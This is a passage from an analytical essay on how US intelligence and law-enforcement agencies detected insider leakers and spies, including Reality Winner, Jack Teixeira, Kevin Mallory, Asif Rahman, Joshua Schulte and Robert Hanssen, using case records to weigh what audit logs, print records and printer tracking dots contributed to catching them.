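Winner started work at an NSA site in Augusta, Georgia, in February 2017 for the contractor Pluribus International. On 5 May the agency issued a top secret report on Russian hacking related to the 2016 US election. Four days later Winner found the report by searching the classified network and printed it. According to *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), the subject was unrelated to her job, and she printed no other intelligence report that month. A few days later she mailed the pages to The Intercept, a news site.

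Monitoring software could have detected little beyond one print job by Winner, who had permission to view the report. She spent 27 to 29 May in Belize, on a trip she had told the agency about in March, and nothing in Garrick's account suggests that anyone was watching her.

The NSA could have learned of the leak almost a week earlier. On 24 May a reporter from The Intercept texted photographs of the pages to a man he knew at another government contractor, asked whether they were genuine, and mentioned that they had come by post with an Augusta postmark. The man thought they were fake and did not tell the NSA about the exchange until about 1 June. By then The Intercept had contacted the agency, on 30 May, and given it a copy.

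The NSA now had a document to search for. Garrick describes what its staff did next:

1. They noticed that the pages in the copy had creases, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out by hand.
2. They looked up who had accessed the report since 5 May and found that six people had printed it.
3. They searched those six people's desk computers and found that only Winner had exchanged e-mails with The Intercept.

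The agency told the FBI on 1 June. By 2 June agents were checking Winner's address and car, and on 3 June they questioned her at home. She admitted printing the report, taking it out of the building and mailing it. The Justice Department's *Federal Government Contractor in Georgia Charged With Removing and Mailing Classified Materials* dates her arrest to 3 June.

Winner's e-mails to The Intercept were less incriminating than they sounded. *How the Feds Nabbed Suspected NSA Leaker Reality Winner* (Hackett, 2017) quotes a security researcher who was astonished that someone would write to The Intercept from work and then leak to it. But Winner wrote from a private account on 30 March, almost six weeks before she printed the report, to ask for transcripts of a podcast. A reply the next day confirmed her subscription. Garrick gives these details in the search-warrant application but leaves them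 out of the arrest affidavit.

Even Winner's podcast request was useful evidence. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that 1 in 100 employees had ever e-mailed The Intercept from a work computer, but that 1 in 5 of the people who would leak to it had done so. If all six were equally suspect at first, finding such e-mails only on Winner's computer makes her (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.01) = 24.75 times as likely to be the leaker as any one of the other five. Her probability of being the leaker rises from 1 in 6 to 24.75 / (24.75 + 5), or 83%. That is a good reason for agents to visit her first, but without her confession it would leave real doubt.

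The audit also depended on Winner having printed the report. If she had copied it by hand or photographed her screen, the print log would have led investigators only to innocent people.

Without a print log, the NSA would still have had the postmark and the reporter's belief that his source worked at the Augusta site. Investigators would have had to question everyone there who could open the report, which might have taken months. The log reduced that work to about three days, but it did not shorten the 21 days between the print job and The Intercept's call.

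### The yellow dots on the page

Many people suspected at the time that tracking dots had exposed Winner. Nearly every colour printer adds a faint pattern of yellow dots, each less than a millimetre across, to its pages, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code* (2017). The pattern is a rectangular grid that repeats across the whole sheet. A reader can see it with a magnifying glass and a blue light, or by enlarging a scan and adjusting its colours.

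In October 2005 a team led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, decoded the hidden dots that one printer, the Xerox DocuColor, left on its pages. According to Boing Boing's *How EFF cracked printers' "hidden dots" code in 2005* (2017), a technologist, an intern and two volunteers compared test pages that supporters had sent in. They found that the dots gave the date and time of printing and the printer's serial number.

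The DocuColor grid has 15 columns and 8 rows. Seven of the rows are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and each column in use holds one number, the sum of the rows that have a dot in that column. Five columns record the minute, hour, day, month and year. For 6.20 on 9 May 2017, the printer puts dots at 16 and 4 in the minute column to make 20, and at 16 and 1 in the year column to make 17. Four more columns hold an eight-digit serial number, two digits in each.

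The remaining row is a check against misreading. The printer adds a dot there whenever a column would otherwise contain an even number of dots, so an even count in any column means the reader has missed a dot or mistaken a speck for one.

Several readers found and decoded the dots within about a day of The Intercept publishing its scan. Tim Bennett tweeted a print time of 6.20 on 9 May 2017 and a serial number, in a message that Nieman Lab reproduced. Robert Graham, who runs the security firm Errata Security, published the same result on his blog and wrote that the NSA almost certainly had a record of who had used the printer at that time.

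In the arrest affidavit, Garrick mentions the creases but not the dots. EFF said only that the dots "could have played a role" in the arrest. They might have let the NSA narrow six print jobs straight to one, if the copy it received had kept its colours. (A comment on the Errata Security blog (2017) suggests that a pure black-and-white scan would have removed them.) But a serial number and a time do not identify a person, so investigators would still have had to look up who was using that printer. The dots were at most another way to reach the same print records.

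Investigators also cannot discover a leak from printer tracking dots, because they need the leaked page, or a good copy of it, to read the dots.

### Teixeira's fourteen months

Teixeira was a computer technician at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. He maintained classified systems, including JWICS, a terminal network for top secret intelligence, and could read what was on them. According to the Air Force Inspector General, the FBI assessed that he began posting classified information to a group on the chat platform Discord as early as February 2022. At first he posted rewritten paragraphs. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents, some of which described troop locations in a current war.

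People in his unit noticed his interest in intelligence up to four times.

| Date | What they noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| July or August 2022 | He was viewing intelligence on top secret sites | Told his supervisor, but wrote nothing down |
| 15 September 2022 | He was viewing it again and writing on a sticky note | Told him to shred the note and stop, and wrote a memo; nobody checked the note |
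| 25 October 2022 | He asked detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer some, apparently from top secret material | Ordered him to stop his "deep dives" and wrote a memo |
| 30 January 2023 | He was viewing intelligence once more | Wrote a memo, told senior members of the squadron and gave security officials a much weaker version |

The Inspector General found that three people in the unit deliberately failed to report such behaviour, although they knew they had to. Some members feared that security officials would "overreact". The security officials never received the memos and opened no investigation.

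None of these incidents exposed the leak, because none of his colleagues is known to have suspected that he was passing on what he read. The Inspector General concludes that proper reporting could have ended the disclosures several months earlier. A full report on the sticky note would have reached security officials about four months before the first photographs, but about seven months after the first posts.

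Teixeira's base had no controls to monitor print jobs and no rules for printed material. On quiet nights, a crew of three was alone in the top secret area, mainly to check the heating and air conditioning and answer the phones. Any of them could print large numbers of documents unnoticed. Teixeira reportedly feared being caught transcribing text at work, so he began taking documents home to photograph. He seems to have worried more about colleagues seeing him than about any record of what he printed.

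Even if an alert had flagged Teixeira's reading, a reviewer would have found it hard to tell whether it was permitted. His unit encouraged its technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings to understand why their work mattered. Many staff also believed, wrongly, that a clearance and a login entitled them to read anything on JWICS.

Events outside the Air Force led to Teixeira's exposure. Members of the Discord group reposted the documents, which spread to larger public sites, and newspapers reported on them on 6 April 2023. According to press accounts of the FBI's arrest affidavit, on 10 April agents interviewed a member of the group, who described a man called Jack in the Air National Guard. Two days later Discord gave the FBI the billing name and address on the account, which were Teixeira's. The FBI arrested him on 13 April. The New York Times published his name the same day, after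 its reporters traced him without access to any government log.

The same press accounts describe two entries in government logs. One showed that Teixeira opened a document in February 2023, about a day before another member of the group reposted information from it. The other showed that he searched a classified network for the word "leak" on 6 April, the day of the first newspaper reports. Both entries strengthened the case against him, but the FBI could learn his name from Discord without them. The February entry had existed for more than a month when the newspapers reported the leak. Teixeira pleaded guilty in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

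Print monitoring might have exposed him sooner. That is a reason to install such controls, but it doesn't show that they have already made detection faster.

### How Mallory came to the FBI's attention

Mallory's clearance ended in October 2012, when he left government service after working for the CIA and the DIA. In February 2017 he was running a failing consultancy from his home and had fallen behind on his mortgage. A supposed recruiter wrote to him on LinkedIn and introduced him to a man called Michael Yang. Yang claimed to work for a think tank in Shanghai, but the FBI believes he was a Chinese intelligence officer.

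According to the appeal judgment in *US v. Kevin Mallory* (Niemeyer, 2022), Mallory spoke to Yang by video on 21 February, flew to China on 10 March and sent him three unclassified documents as samples. On a second trip in April, Yang gave him a Samsung phone with software for secret messages. Customs officers in Chicago searched Mallory when he returned on 21 April and found $16,500 in cash, although he had declared that he was carrying no more than $10,000. He told them the phone was a present for his wife, and they let him go.

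A few days later Mallory paid a clerk at a FedEx shop near his home to scan 47 pages of classified documents onto a memory card and shred the originals. On 1 May he began sending them to Yang, and at least two got through.

It is less clear who first suspected Mallory, and when. He had asked former colleagues at the CIA to put him in touch with people who worked on China. One of them, Ralph Stephenson, testified that he found the request "extremely inappropriate" and reported it to a security officer, according to Courthouse News. A covert CIA officer testified to doing much the same. Prosecutors say in CBS News' *How a former CIA officer was caught betraying his country* that colleagues' reports brought him to law enforcement's attention.

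Accounts differ on the dates of these messages. iNFOnews reports testimony from a CIA analyst and a CIA contractor that Mallory contacted them in February. Prosecutor Jennifer Gellie told the jury that the April customs search had frightened him into contacting former colleagues. Both versions may be partly right, since *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Criminal Complaint and Arrest Warrant*, by FBI agent Green (2017), describes Mallory approaching former co-workers in about March and one of them again in April, after the search.

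The order matters because an early report could explain why customs officers searched Mallory. In a message that the FBI later recovered, he told Yang that it had been "dicey" when the officers asked for him by name. If they did, someone had probably flagged him before he landed. But Green describes the search as an ordinary border inspection, and neither he nor CBS News links it to the colleagues' reports.

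Mallory then went to the CIA himself, telling an investigator there on 12 May that he believed Chinese intelligence had approached him and offering to bring in the phone. Prosecutors called this a cover story. His lawyer argued that Mallory had been luring the Chinese officers into a trap, but the jury rejected that claim. The lawyer also argued that Mallory was in court only because he had gone to the CIA, which is close to the truth.

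On 24 May Mallory went to a hotel in Ashburn, Virginia, expecting to meet the CIA again, and found FBI agents and a computer examiner waiting. He denied sending any secrets and agreed to demonstrate the phone, apparently because he believed it had deleted his messages. When he opened the secure mode, some of the conversation with Yang appeared. In one message he had offered to bring "the remainder of the documents" to China in June.

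Courthouse News' *Ex-CIA Contractor Found Guilty of Giving Secrets to China* reports testimony that could explain Mallory's mistake. An engineer, James Hamrock, said the app may have crashed and left the conversation in a backlog. If so, the FBI learned of his spying from a record that survived by accident on a phone supplied by Chinese intelligence.

By about 2 June technicians had recovered more messages. Mallory was arrested on 22 June, according to the Justice Department. Agents searched his house that day and found a memory card containing the scanned documents, wrapped in foil at the back of a cupboard. They later matched the scans to surveillance video from the FedEx shop. A jury convicted him in June 2018, and the trial judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in May 2019.

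Unlike in most cases, investigators knew who Kevin Mallory was before they knew that he had sent classified documents, so they did not have to search for a culprit.

### Where Mallory's documents came from

Mallory no longer had access to a government network in 2017, so he could not have opened classified files on one. The papers he sold dated from his years in government. One of the two documents that reached Yang summarised a presentation Mallory had given at the DIA, in which he had proposed an operation against China involving a couple he had handled as secret sources. He also scanned 13 pages of the presentation itself.

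Most of the rest came from the CIA. The South China Morning Post's *Former CIA officer accused of spying for China denied bail* reports that Green testified that the material included six classified CIA documents and one from the DIA. An eighth item contained both typed and handwritten pages.

Mallory must have had these papers since October 2012 at the latest, unless somebody still in government supplied them, which prosecutors did not allege. Press reports of the trial do not explain how he got them out. He told Yang that he had blacked out a top secret marking because he "had to get it out without the chance of discovery", which sounds as if he carried the page past guards. But he was pressing Yang for more money at the time and had a reason to exaggerate the risk.

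According to court records cited by the Virginia Gazette (2018), the DIA let Mallory go in 2011 partly because he had shared details of the same proposal with a private intelligence contractor. Six years later he still had a paper copy of part of the presentation.

How long Mallory went undetected depends on which act counts as the first betrayal. The FBI discovered his messages 23 days after he first sent a classified document, and at least four and a half years after he took the papers home. Keeping secret papers at home is a lesser crime than selling them, but taking them was the last step his former employers' systems could have recorded, because he did everything after that through LinkedIn, a FedEx shop and a Chinese phone.

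### How much of the speed the logs explain

Of the three cases, Winner's best supports the claim that audit trails have shortened detection. A log audit identified her as a suspect within about three days, and no other method available to the NSA seems nearly as quick. Prosecutors used logs as supporting evidence against Teixeira. There is no public report that logs helped in Mallory's case.

The public record does not show that monitoring raised the first alarm in any of the three cases. The FBI could have left such an alarm out of its affidavits, but that is unlikely for Winner, given what prompted the NSA's audit. Teixeira could still search a classified network on the day the newspapers broke the story, which suggests that nobody had singled him out before then. Mallory's case is the least certain because secret surveillance of his Chinese contacts could have led the FBI to him, though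 that would not have been an audit of his former employers' systems.

Faster audits could have saved very little time in the two leak cases. About 84% of the time between Winner's print job and her arrest passed before The Intercept contacted the NSA. About 98% of the time between Teixeira's first posts and his arrest passed before the newspaper reports. In the stages below, Mallory's case starts with the first classified document he sent.

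| Person | Trigger | Undetected period | Attribution time | Identification to arrest | Role of government logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Winner | The Intercept sent the NSA a copy | 21 days | About 3 days | About 1 day | Narrowed the search to six people, then to one |
| Jack Teixeira | Documents spread publicly and newspapers reported on them | About 14 months | About 6 days | 1 day | Added evidence of what he had opened and searched for |
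| Kevin Mallory | Colleagues' reports and his own approach to the CIA, then messages on his phone | 23 days | None, as investigators already knew him | 29 days | None known |

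## Why public leaks are traced faster than covert espionage is found

The NSA took about three days to identify Reality Winner, starting from a copy of the report she had leaked. A published document is an unusually good starting point because it proves that someone broke the rules and shows which document got out. It also limits the dates, because the leaker must have copied the document after it was finished and before it was published. Investigators can then look up who handled it in that period.

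When a foreign intelligence service secretly receives the same document, the owner learns of it only if a defector or an ally passes on a warning, as in Ruth Calder's case.

### Looking up a known document

Suppose 10,000 people have access to a classified network and 1% of them open any given document. If one document appears in a newspaper, the access log will list the 100 people who opened it. The leaker should be among them if he used his own account.

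Suppose a second document leaks, and opening one document doesn't make someone more or less likely to open the other. On average, 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 person would have opened both by chance. The list shrinks from about 100 names to the leaker and perhaps one innocent colleague. After a third document, the chance that any innocent person is still on the list is only about 1%.

Real readers do not choose documents independently, because they open them for their work and colleagues work on the same subjects. For example, a network might have a team of 100 specialists who each open 80% of the reports in their field, and 9,900 other users who each open 0.2% of them. A single report still has about 100 readers, 80 of them specialists. But 64 of the specialists will have opened both of any two reports, and about 33 will have opened all of any five. A leaker on the team can therefore hide among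 colleagues even after several leaks.

A leaker from outside the team is much easier to find. Of the other 9,900 users, an average of only 0.04 would have opened both reports, so the leaker would probably be the only person on the list with no reason to have opened them.

### Henry Frese and the 26 readers

Henry Frese was a counterterrorism analyst at the DIA. Between early May and mid-July 2018, a news outlet published eight articles containing secrets from five intelligence reports on foreign weapons. Government audit logs showed that 26 people had opened all five reports, according to FBI agent Kim's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Search and Seizure Warrant*.

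If each of 10,000 users had a 1% chance of opening any given report, independently of the others, there would be about one chance in a million that any innocent person had opened all five reports. For 26 people to have opened all five by chance, about 30% of users would have to open each report. It is far more likely that most of the 26 followed the subject for their jobs.

The DIA's logs showed that Frese had searched for terms related to the five reports, which had nothing to do with his counterterrorism work. In spring 2018 the reporter who wrote the articles called him. The next day he ran one of these searches and, 29 minutes later, opened one of the reports. Public records showed that he and the reporter had shared an address for a year, and telephone records listed 508 calls between them from March 2018 to October 2019.

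Even with this evidence available, the FBI took more than a year to arrest Frese. The earliest step against him that Kim dates is a June 2019 request that his telephone company preserve records, about 13 months after the first article. A judge approved a wiretap in August, and the FBI arrested Frese in October. Kim does not say when the FBI ran the audit, so the FBI may have suspected Frese long before June and spent the time gathering evidence.

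The form of the leak may also have slowed the FBI. The articles contained information from the reports instead of copies of them, so officials had to work out which reports the articles drew on before they could look up who had read them. Frese kept leaking in the meantime. On 24 September 2019 he opened two more reports outside his field, and that evening he described their contents to a second journalist by telephone while the FBI was listening.

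### Searching for an unknown spy

To find a covert spy without a tip, investigators have to search everyone. Suppose a government monitors 1,000,000 users, 10 of whom are spies. Its software flags 90% of the spies and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Innocent users | about 1,000 | about 998,990 | 999,990 |
| All users | about 1,009 | about 998,991 | 1,000,000 |

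Only 9 of the 1,009 people flagged, or 0.9%, are spies. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the software could flag no more than 9 innocent people in a million, a false-alarm rate about 110 times lower.

The list is not much worse than the one from a single leaked document, which has the leaker among about 101 people. But investigators can do much more with the names from a leak. They know that someone leaked and that the leaker is probably on the list, so they can question everyone on it until they find the leaker. They can also ask specific questions, such as who printed the document that week and who knows the reporter.

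Investigators working through the 1,009 alerts have no particular act to ask about, and they don't know that nine of the people flagged are spies. If they look into an analyst and find nothing, she may be innocent or a careful spy.

At 40 hours an alert, about 20 people could review the whole list in a year, so the workload alone would not rule out such a search. But monitoring software assesses users repeatedly. If it reassessed everyone each month with the same error rate, it would produce about 12,000 false alerts a year and require about 240 reviewers.

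One possible remedy is to require two different warnings about the same person, such as unusual printing and unusual working hours. If the two were independent and equally accurate, about eight spies (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) and one innocent user would trigger both. The same arithmetic makes a second leaked document so useful, and it has the same weakness, which is that the two signals may not be independent. A system administrator on the night shift, for example, may copy large numbers of files at odd hours every week for good reasons.

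The invented figures also overstate what the software can do. A spy who passes on only what he reads for his job may do nothing unusual on the network, and no setting would then flag 90% of such spies.

### Asif Rahman's three sets of documents

Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, leaked some documents that appeared online and others that apparently did not, so his case allows a comparison between the two kinds of leak by the same person. He pleaded guilty in January 2025 and admitted leaking three sets of documents.

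| When he printed them | Documents | What became of them | Known official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 5, secret and top secret | He gave them to several people; no known publication | None before his arrest |
| Autumn 2024, apparently before 17 October | 10, top secret | He gave them to several people; no known publication | None before his arrest |
| 17 October 2024 | 2, top secret | Online by 18 October | Indictment on 7 November, arrest on 12 November |

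He handled the first two sets in much the same way. The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst's Plea Deal Adds Further Intrigue To Espionage Act Prosecution* (2025) summarises the statement of facts he agreed with prosecutors. According to that summary, he carried the printouts home in a backpack and gave reproductions to people who had no right to them. He then deleted his copies, took the printouts back to work and shredded them. He had altered the spring documents to hide where they came from.

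The October documents described Israel's preparations for a strike on Iran. Rahman printed them less than a day after their authors had created them, and a channel on the messaging app Telegram soon posted photographs of the pages. The Dissenter's *US Prosecutors Unable To Persuade Judge That Accused CIA Leaker Must Stay* (2024) describes how the government traced them:

1. Within 24 hours, an agency confirmed that the documents were genuine and worked out which government application the leaker had probably used to open them.
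2. That application makes a new PDF each time someone opens a document, gives it a unique address and logs the user.
3. Investigators looked for anyone who had opened both documents in the format seen online, had done so before the post appeared, and had also printed both. Only one user in the whole government had.

The two documents covered the same subject, so their readers must have overlapped heavily. The format, the print jobs and the very short period helped narrow the list. Rizzo's *Former CIA analyst pleads guilty in leak of secret files on Israel* reports that investigators traced the download to Rahman's workstation at the US embassy in Phnom Penh, Cambodia.

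To cover his tracks, Rahman deleted more than 1.5 gigabytes of data, Rizzo writes, and destroyed the phone and router he had used to send the files. But the application ran on servers in Virginia, and its log survived.

The FBI arrested Rahman 26 days after he printed the October documents. By then at least four months had passed since the spring leak, and nothing in the public record suggests that anyone had noticed it. The indictment covered only the October documents. According to The Dissenter's *CIA Analyst Sentenced To Prison For Releasing Documents On Israel's Plans*, Rahman began cooperating almost immediately and told the government what he had done and with whom. Officials may have learned of the earlier leaks from him, or from checking his old print jobs once they had his name.

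The comparison is imperfect. Rahman worked in Virginia in the spring and in Cambodia by October, so the monitoring around him may have changed. Nobody has said publicly who received the earlier documents. Still, the same man disclosed documents from the same employer each time, all within a few months, and only the leak that appeared online is known to have started an investigation.

Rahman's leaks that stayed hidden may also have been worse than those that became public. At his June 2025 sentencing, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles said of his conduct that "what is on the public record is small to me", according to The Intercept's *Trump Appointee Wanted to Lock Up CIA Leaker for a Decade* (2025). She gave him three years and one month in prison.

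### The Supreme Court's draft opinion

Investigators can fail to identify a leaker even after the leaked document is published. On 2 May 2022 the news site Politico published a draft of the US Supreme Court's opinion overturning the constitutional right to abortion. Investigators knew which document had leaked and that its author had circulated it on 10 February, but more than eight months after publication they still could not identify the leaker.

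One reason was that reading the draft was part of many people's jobs. The Court's Marshal, who led the inquiry, counted 82 employees with access to the draft, besides the Justices, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Statement of the Court Concerning the Leak Investigation* (2023). Most were law clerks and permanent staff on a mailing list for opinions. Investigators can use an access log to rule out 99% of users when only 1% opened a document, but here they could rule out hardly anyone who worked on opinions.

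Print records might have narrowed the list, as they did in Winner's case, but at least 34 employees had printed the draft, many more than once. The investigators learned this mainly from interviews, because the logs showed very few of the print jobs. Some network printers kept little information. Many others were desk printers that were not connected to the network and stored records of only about the last 60 documents. A desk printer that handled ten jobs a day would have overwritten a job from 10 February within six working days, and the investigation did not begin until 5 May. The Marshal's staff collected the logs of 46 such printers and found nothing relevant.

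The Supreme Court's investigators could not completely rule out that someone had e-mailed the draft opinion to an outsider, because the Court's systems had little capacity for logging or search. They also compared Politico's image of the draft with sample pages from the Court's printers and copiers, but this produced no result. They interviewed 97 employees in 126 interviews, and all denied leaking the draft. The Marshal adds that most of her staff's leads came from the computer evidence, despite its limits, and very few came from the interviews.

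By January 2023 the investigators had not identified anyone even on the balance of probabilities. They also could not rule out that somebody had left a copy in a public place.

The Supreme Court published an account of its failure to identify who leaked the draft Dobbs opinion, but intelligence agencies rarely do this. Successful investigations tend to end in court, where they become public. The known cases therefore probably make public leaks look easier to trace than they are.

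### The Shadow Brokers

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The newest files in its first release dated from 2013, so someone could have copied them at any time in the following three years, compared with a period of about a day in Rahman's case. Every employee and contractor who had handled the tools since 2013 was a possible source.

The culprit may not have been an employee. NSA operators use such tools on computers outside the agency, and security researchers suggested that a hacker had found a set left behind on one of them. In that case the NSA's own access logs would not show the theft, and investigators would lack the record they needed, a list of every place where a copy of the tools had ended up.

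Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had hoarded a huge amount of classified material at home, was an obvious suspect. The FBI arrested him that same month, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in 2019 for keeping classified documents. But prosecutors never charged him with supplying the Shadow Brokers, and no one else is publicly known to have been charged with it.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

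On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Six days later the FBI searched the flat of Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, but proving his guilt took more than five years.

Schulte came under suspicion quickly because so few people could have taken the material. emptywheel's *Judge Crotty Should Let Joshua Schulte Test His Theory of Defense Forensically* (2019), a blog post that quotes government filings, reports that fewer than 200 employees worked in the group that used the network. The government thought the files had come from a backup server, which only three to five people could open. Schulte had also fallen out with a colleague and his managers before resigning in November 2016, and had drafted a letter warning that someone could put the network's contents on the internet.

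The records needed to prove the case against Schulte were poor. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) found that the network had no user activity monitoring and no robust audit of its servers. Users also shared administrators' passwords, so a log entry under an administrator's account did not prove who had used it. The task force could not determine how much data Schulte had taken, and its estimate ranged from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes.

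Schulte also had the skills to remove some of the evidence. The *Schulte Timeline* on emptywheel, which links to court records, lists what he did on the evening of 20 April 2016. At 5.30 he saved a snapshot, a stored state of the system that an administrator can restore. He restored an older version of the system and at 5.42 began copying a backup dated 3 March. At 6.51 he went back to the snapshot, which would have discarded changes made since he saved it, and four minutes later he deleted the snapshot.

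The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported in May that prosecutors had identified Schulte as the suspect but had not been able to charge him with the leak. They charged him that June. At his trial in early 2020, his lawyer argued that the CIA's security was so bad that nobody could tell who the leaker was, according to CPO Magazine. The jury could not agree on the main charges, but a second jury convicted him in July 2022.

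Better logs would probably have shortened the prosecution by years, but they could hardly have helped investigators find a suspect much sooner than six days after publication. The larger delay came before publication. WikiLeaks made its first release 321 days after Schulte copied the backup, and the CIA task force says the agency did not know of the theft until WikiLeaks announced it. Re (2018) reports for Fox News that an investigation began before the publication. WikiLeaks had been hinting at the release since early February 2017, which might explain why the two accounts differ, but even those hints began more than nine months after the theft.

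If Schulte had given the files to a hostile state that kept them secret, the CIA "might still be unaware of the loss", the task force wrote in October 2017, a year and a half after the theft. It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computers that individual parts of the CIA ran for their own work, outside the better-protected main network.

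## Spies who lasted for years on networked systems

The CIA learned of Joshua Schulte's theft because WikiLeaks published what he stole. Premise 3 is about insiders whose recipients keep quiet, and the best evidence on it comes from spies who continued for years while their employers' computers recorded at least some of what they did.

Records can fail to expose such a spy for three reasons. There may be no record, because he took paper, spoke from memory or used a system that logged nothing. There may be a record that nobody read. Or a reviewer may have read it and found nothing odd, because the spy opened only what his job allowed. Better logging fixes the first problem and more reviewers fix the second, but neither exposes a spy whose access looks like ordinary work.

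### Robert Hanssen's searches

Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career there in counterintelligence work against the Soviet Union and Russia. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, divides his own spying into three periods.

| Period | Recipient | Length |
|---|---|---|
| November 1979 to spring 1981 | GRU, Soviet military intelligence | About 1½ years |
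| October 1985 to December 1991 | KGB | About 6 years |
| July 1999 to February 2001 | The KGB's Russian successor | About 1½ years |

Robert Hanssen was arrested more than 21 years after he first approached the GRU, but he spied for only about nine of those years.

In the first two periods the FBI had few records to check. Hanssen spent hours in a New York file room reading about Soviet espionage cases unrelated to his work, and nobody monitored who used the room. In late 1986 the FBI learned that the Soviets had arrested its two most important sources in the KGB, Sergey Motorin and Valeriy Martynov. Hanssen and Aldrich Ames had each betrayed both men a year earlier. A six-person task force tried to list everyone in the FBI with access to the two cases, but document controls were so poor that it could not. It investigated no one and reported in September 1987 that it had no evidence of a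 Soviet spy in the FBI.

By the third period, the FBI had an audit trail. In 1995 it introduced Automated Case Support (ACS), a database of its investigations. Hanssen had just moved to a liaison job at the State Department, where nobody supervised him, and the FBI gave him a computer connected to ACS.

*A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs under former FBI director William Webster, describes Robert Hanssen's searches. He looked for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the names of agents on espionage squads and the code names of their investigations. He also searched for "espionage" and "dead drops", the hiding places where spies leave packages, and checked administrative files for signs that the FBI had assigned staff to watch the places he used.

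In *Testimony of Kenneth H. Senser*, the FBI's security chief told Congress that Hanssen's legitimate permissions were enough for him to exploit ACS without breaking into it. The search engine ignored certain words, such as "secret", so he searched for terms he knew from his years in counterintelligence. He could often read a short description of a restricted document because colleagues had filled in that field without restricting it. About 500 of the documents he opened should have been more tightly restricted.

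ACS also let Hanssen follow the FBI's search for him. In spring 1999 he came across its investigation into a Russian spy inside an American agency. Hanssen was the spy, but the FBI suspected a CIA officer, whose name Hanssen found within a day. He later worked out that the FBI had closed the investigation, because the file showed that agents had removed their surveillance devices from the officer's home, and nobody had added to it since. The Inspector General concludes that Hanssen went back to spying that year because he had found this case and because he was in debt.

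### Why nobody read the log

The FBI's Automated Case Support system had an audit function, as Justice Department regulations required, but the FBI didn't review anyone's audit trail until somebody made an allegation against that person. After Hanssen's arrest, FBI staff went through his logs and identified thousands of files that he had downloaded or kept on screen long enough to read or print.

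Reading the audit logs earlier would have been feasible. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 25,000 people used ACS and that one in 50 looked up their own name each year out of curiosity. If one in 50 of those 500 people had also searched for their home address or for dead drops, a reviewer would have had ten innocent employees to look into, plus Hanssen. This is far fewer than the thousand false alarms in the search for an unknown spy among a million users, because Hanssen's searches were so unusual. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that an audit would have marked him as worth investigating.

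ACS had a primitive alert, called a "silent hit", that told the agent in charge of some kinds of restricted case when someone without access had searched for it. But the agent first had to restrict the case properly, and many FBI staff didn't know that they could. According to the Inspector General, agents in 2003 still received no such notice in real time.

The FBI also received other warnings about Hanssen and did not pursue them. Its computer specialists found a password-breaking program on his machine at the State Department and reported it to the security manager. Hanssen said he had needed it to install a colour printer, and nobody took the matter further. Earlier, in August 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash that Hanssen's wife had found in a drawer. The supervisor dismissed the report. Since the FBI did not pursue either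 warning, it might well have ignored an alert from ACS too.

It is also doubtful that Hanssen would have typed the same searches if he had expected anyone to look. He told the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs that under monitoring he "probably wouldn't have been making the kind of queries" he made. He told debriefers that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection very great. That may be true, but it is also a convenient claim for a convicted spy. A more cautious Hanssen could have stuck to his usual method, which the commission describes as collecting what crossed his desk or came up in conversation. His logs would then have looked like those of any FBI supervisor reading FBI documents. The case is strong evidence that the FBI missed an easy chance to catch him, but weaker evidence that routine reviews catch spies who know about them.

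### The file from Moscow

After Ames's arrest in 1994, the FBI had reports of another mole who had done even more damage. It spent years investigating a CIA officer and sent the Justice Department a 70-page report that treated him as the spy. It never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees.

In the autumn of 2000 the FBI approached several former Russian intelligence officers, according to Time's *The FBI Spy*. One of them had a file on the mole. A historian interviewed in LAist's *Robert Hanssen a brief history* puts the price at $7 million. The file did not name Hanssen because the Russians had never learned his name. But they had kept a piece of a plastic rubbish bag he had used to wrap a delivery, and a tape of a telephone call he had made to a KGB officer in August 1986. The FBI's laboratory matched two fingerprints on the bag to Hanssen's, and colleagues recognised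 his voice on the tape.

The FBI then quickly lured Hanssen back to headquarters with a supposed promotion so that agents could watch him. They arrested him on 18 February 2001 after he left a package for the Russians in a Virginia park.

On the definitions used here, Hanssen's undetected period lasted about seven years, from November 1979 until the FBI learned of its losses in late 1986. Attributing the losses to him took another 14 years. These figures are approximate because Ames had caused some of the same losses, and the FBI knew nothing about Hanssen's first period of spying until he confessed to it. Reading the ACS logs could have cut at most about five years from those 14, since the system dates only from 1995. It might have prevented his third period of spying, but it would have come too late to save Motorin or Martynov.

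The FBI promised to audit its computers more closely after 2001. Leandro Aragoncillo, an FBI analyst arrested in September 2005, was an early test. In three and a half months he downloaded and printed 101 sensitive documents about the Philippines, 37 of them secret, and sent them to current and former Philippine officials, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007). He also admitted to taking documents from the Vice President's office, where he had worked earlier. Press accounts say that he drew attention to himself by contacting immigration officials on behalf of a detained friend, and that the FBI then examined his computer use. The FBI was now willing to read an employee's log, but apparently still needed a prompt from outside. The Inspector General called the FBI's progress "mixed".

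### Kendall Myers and Manuel Rocha

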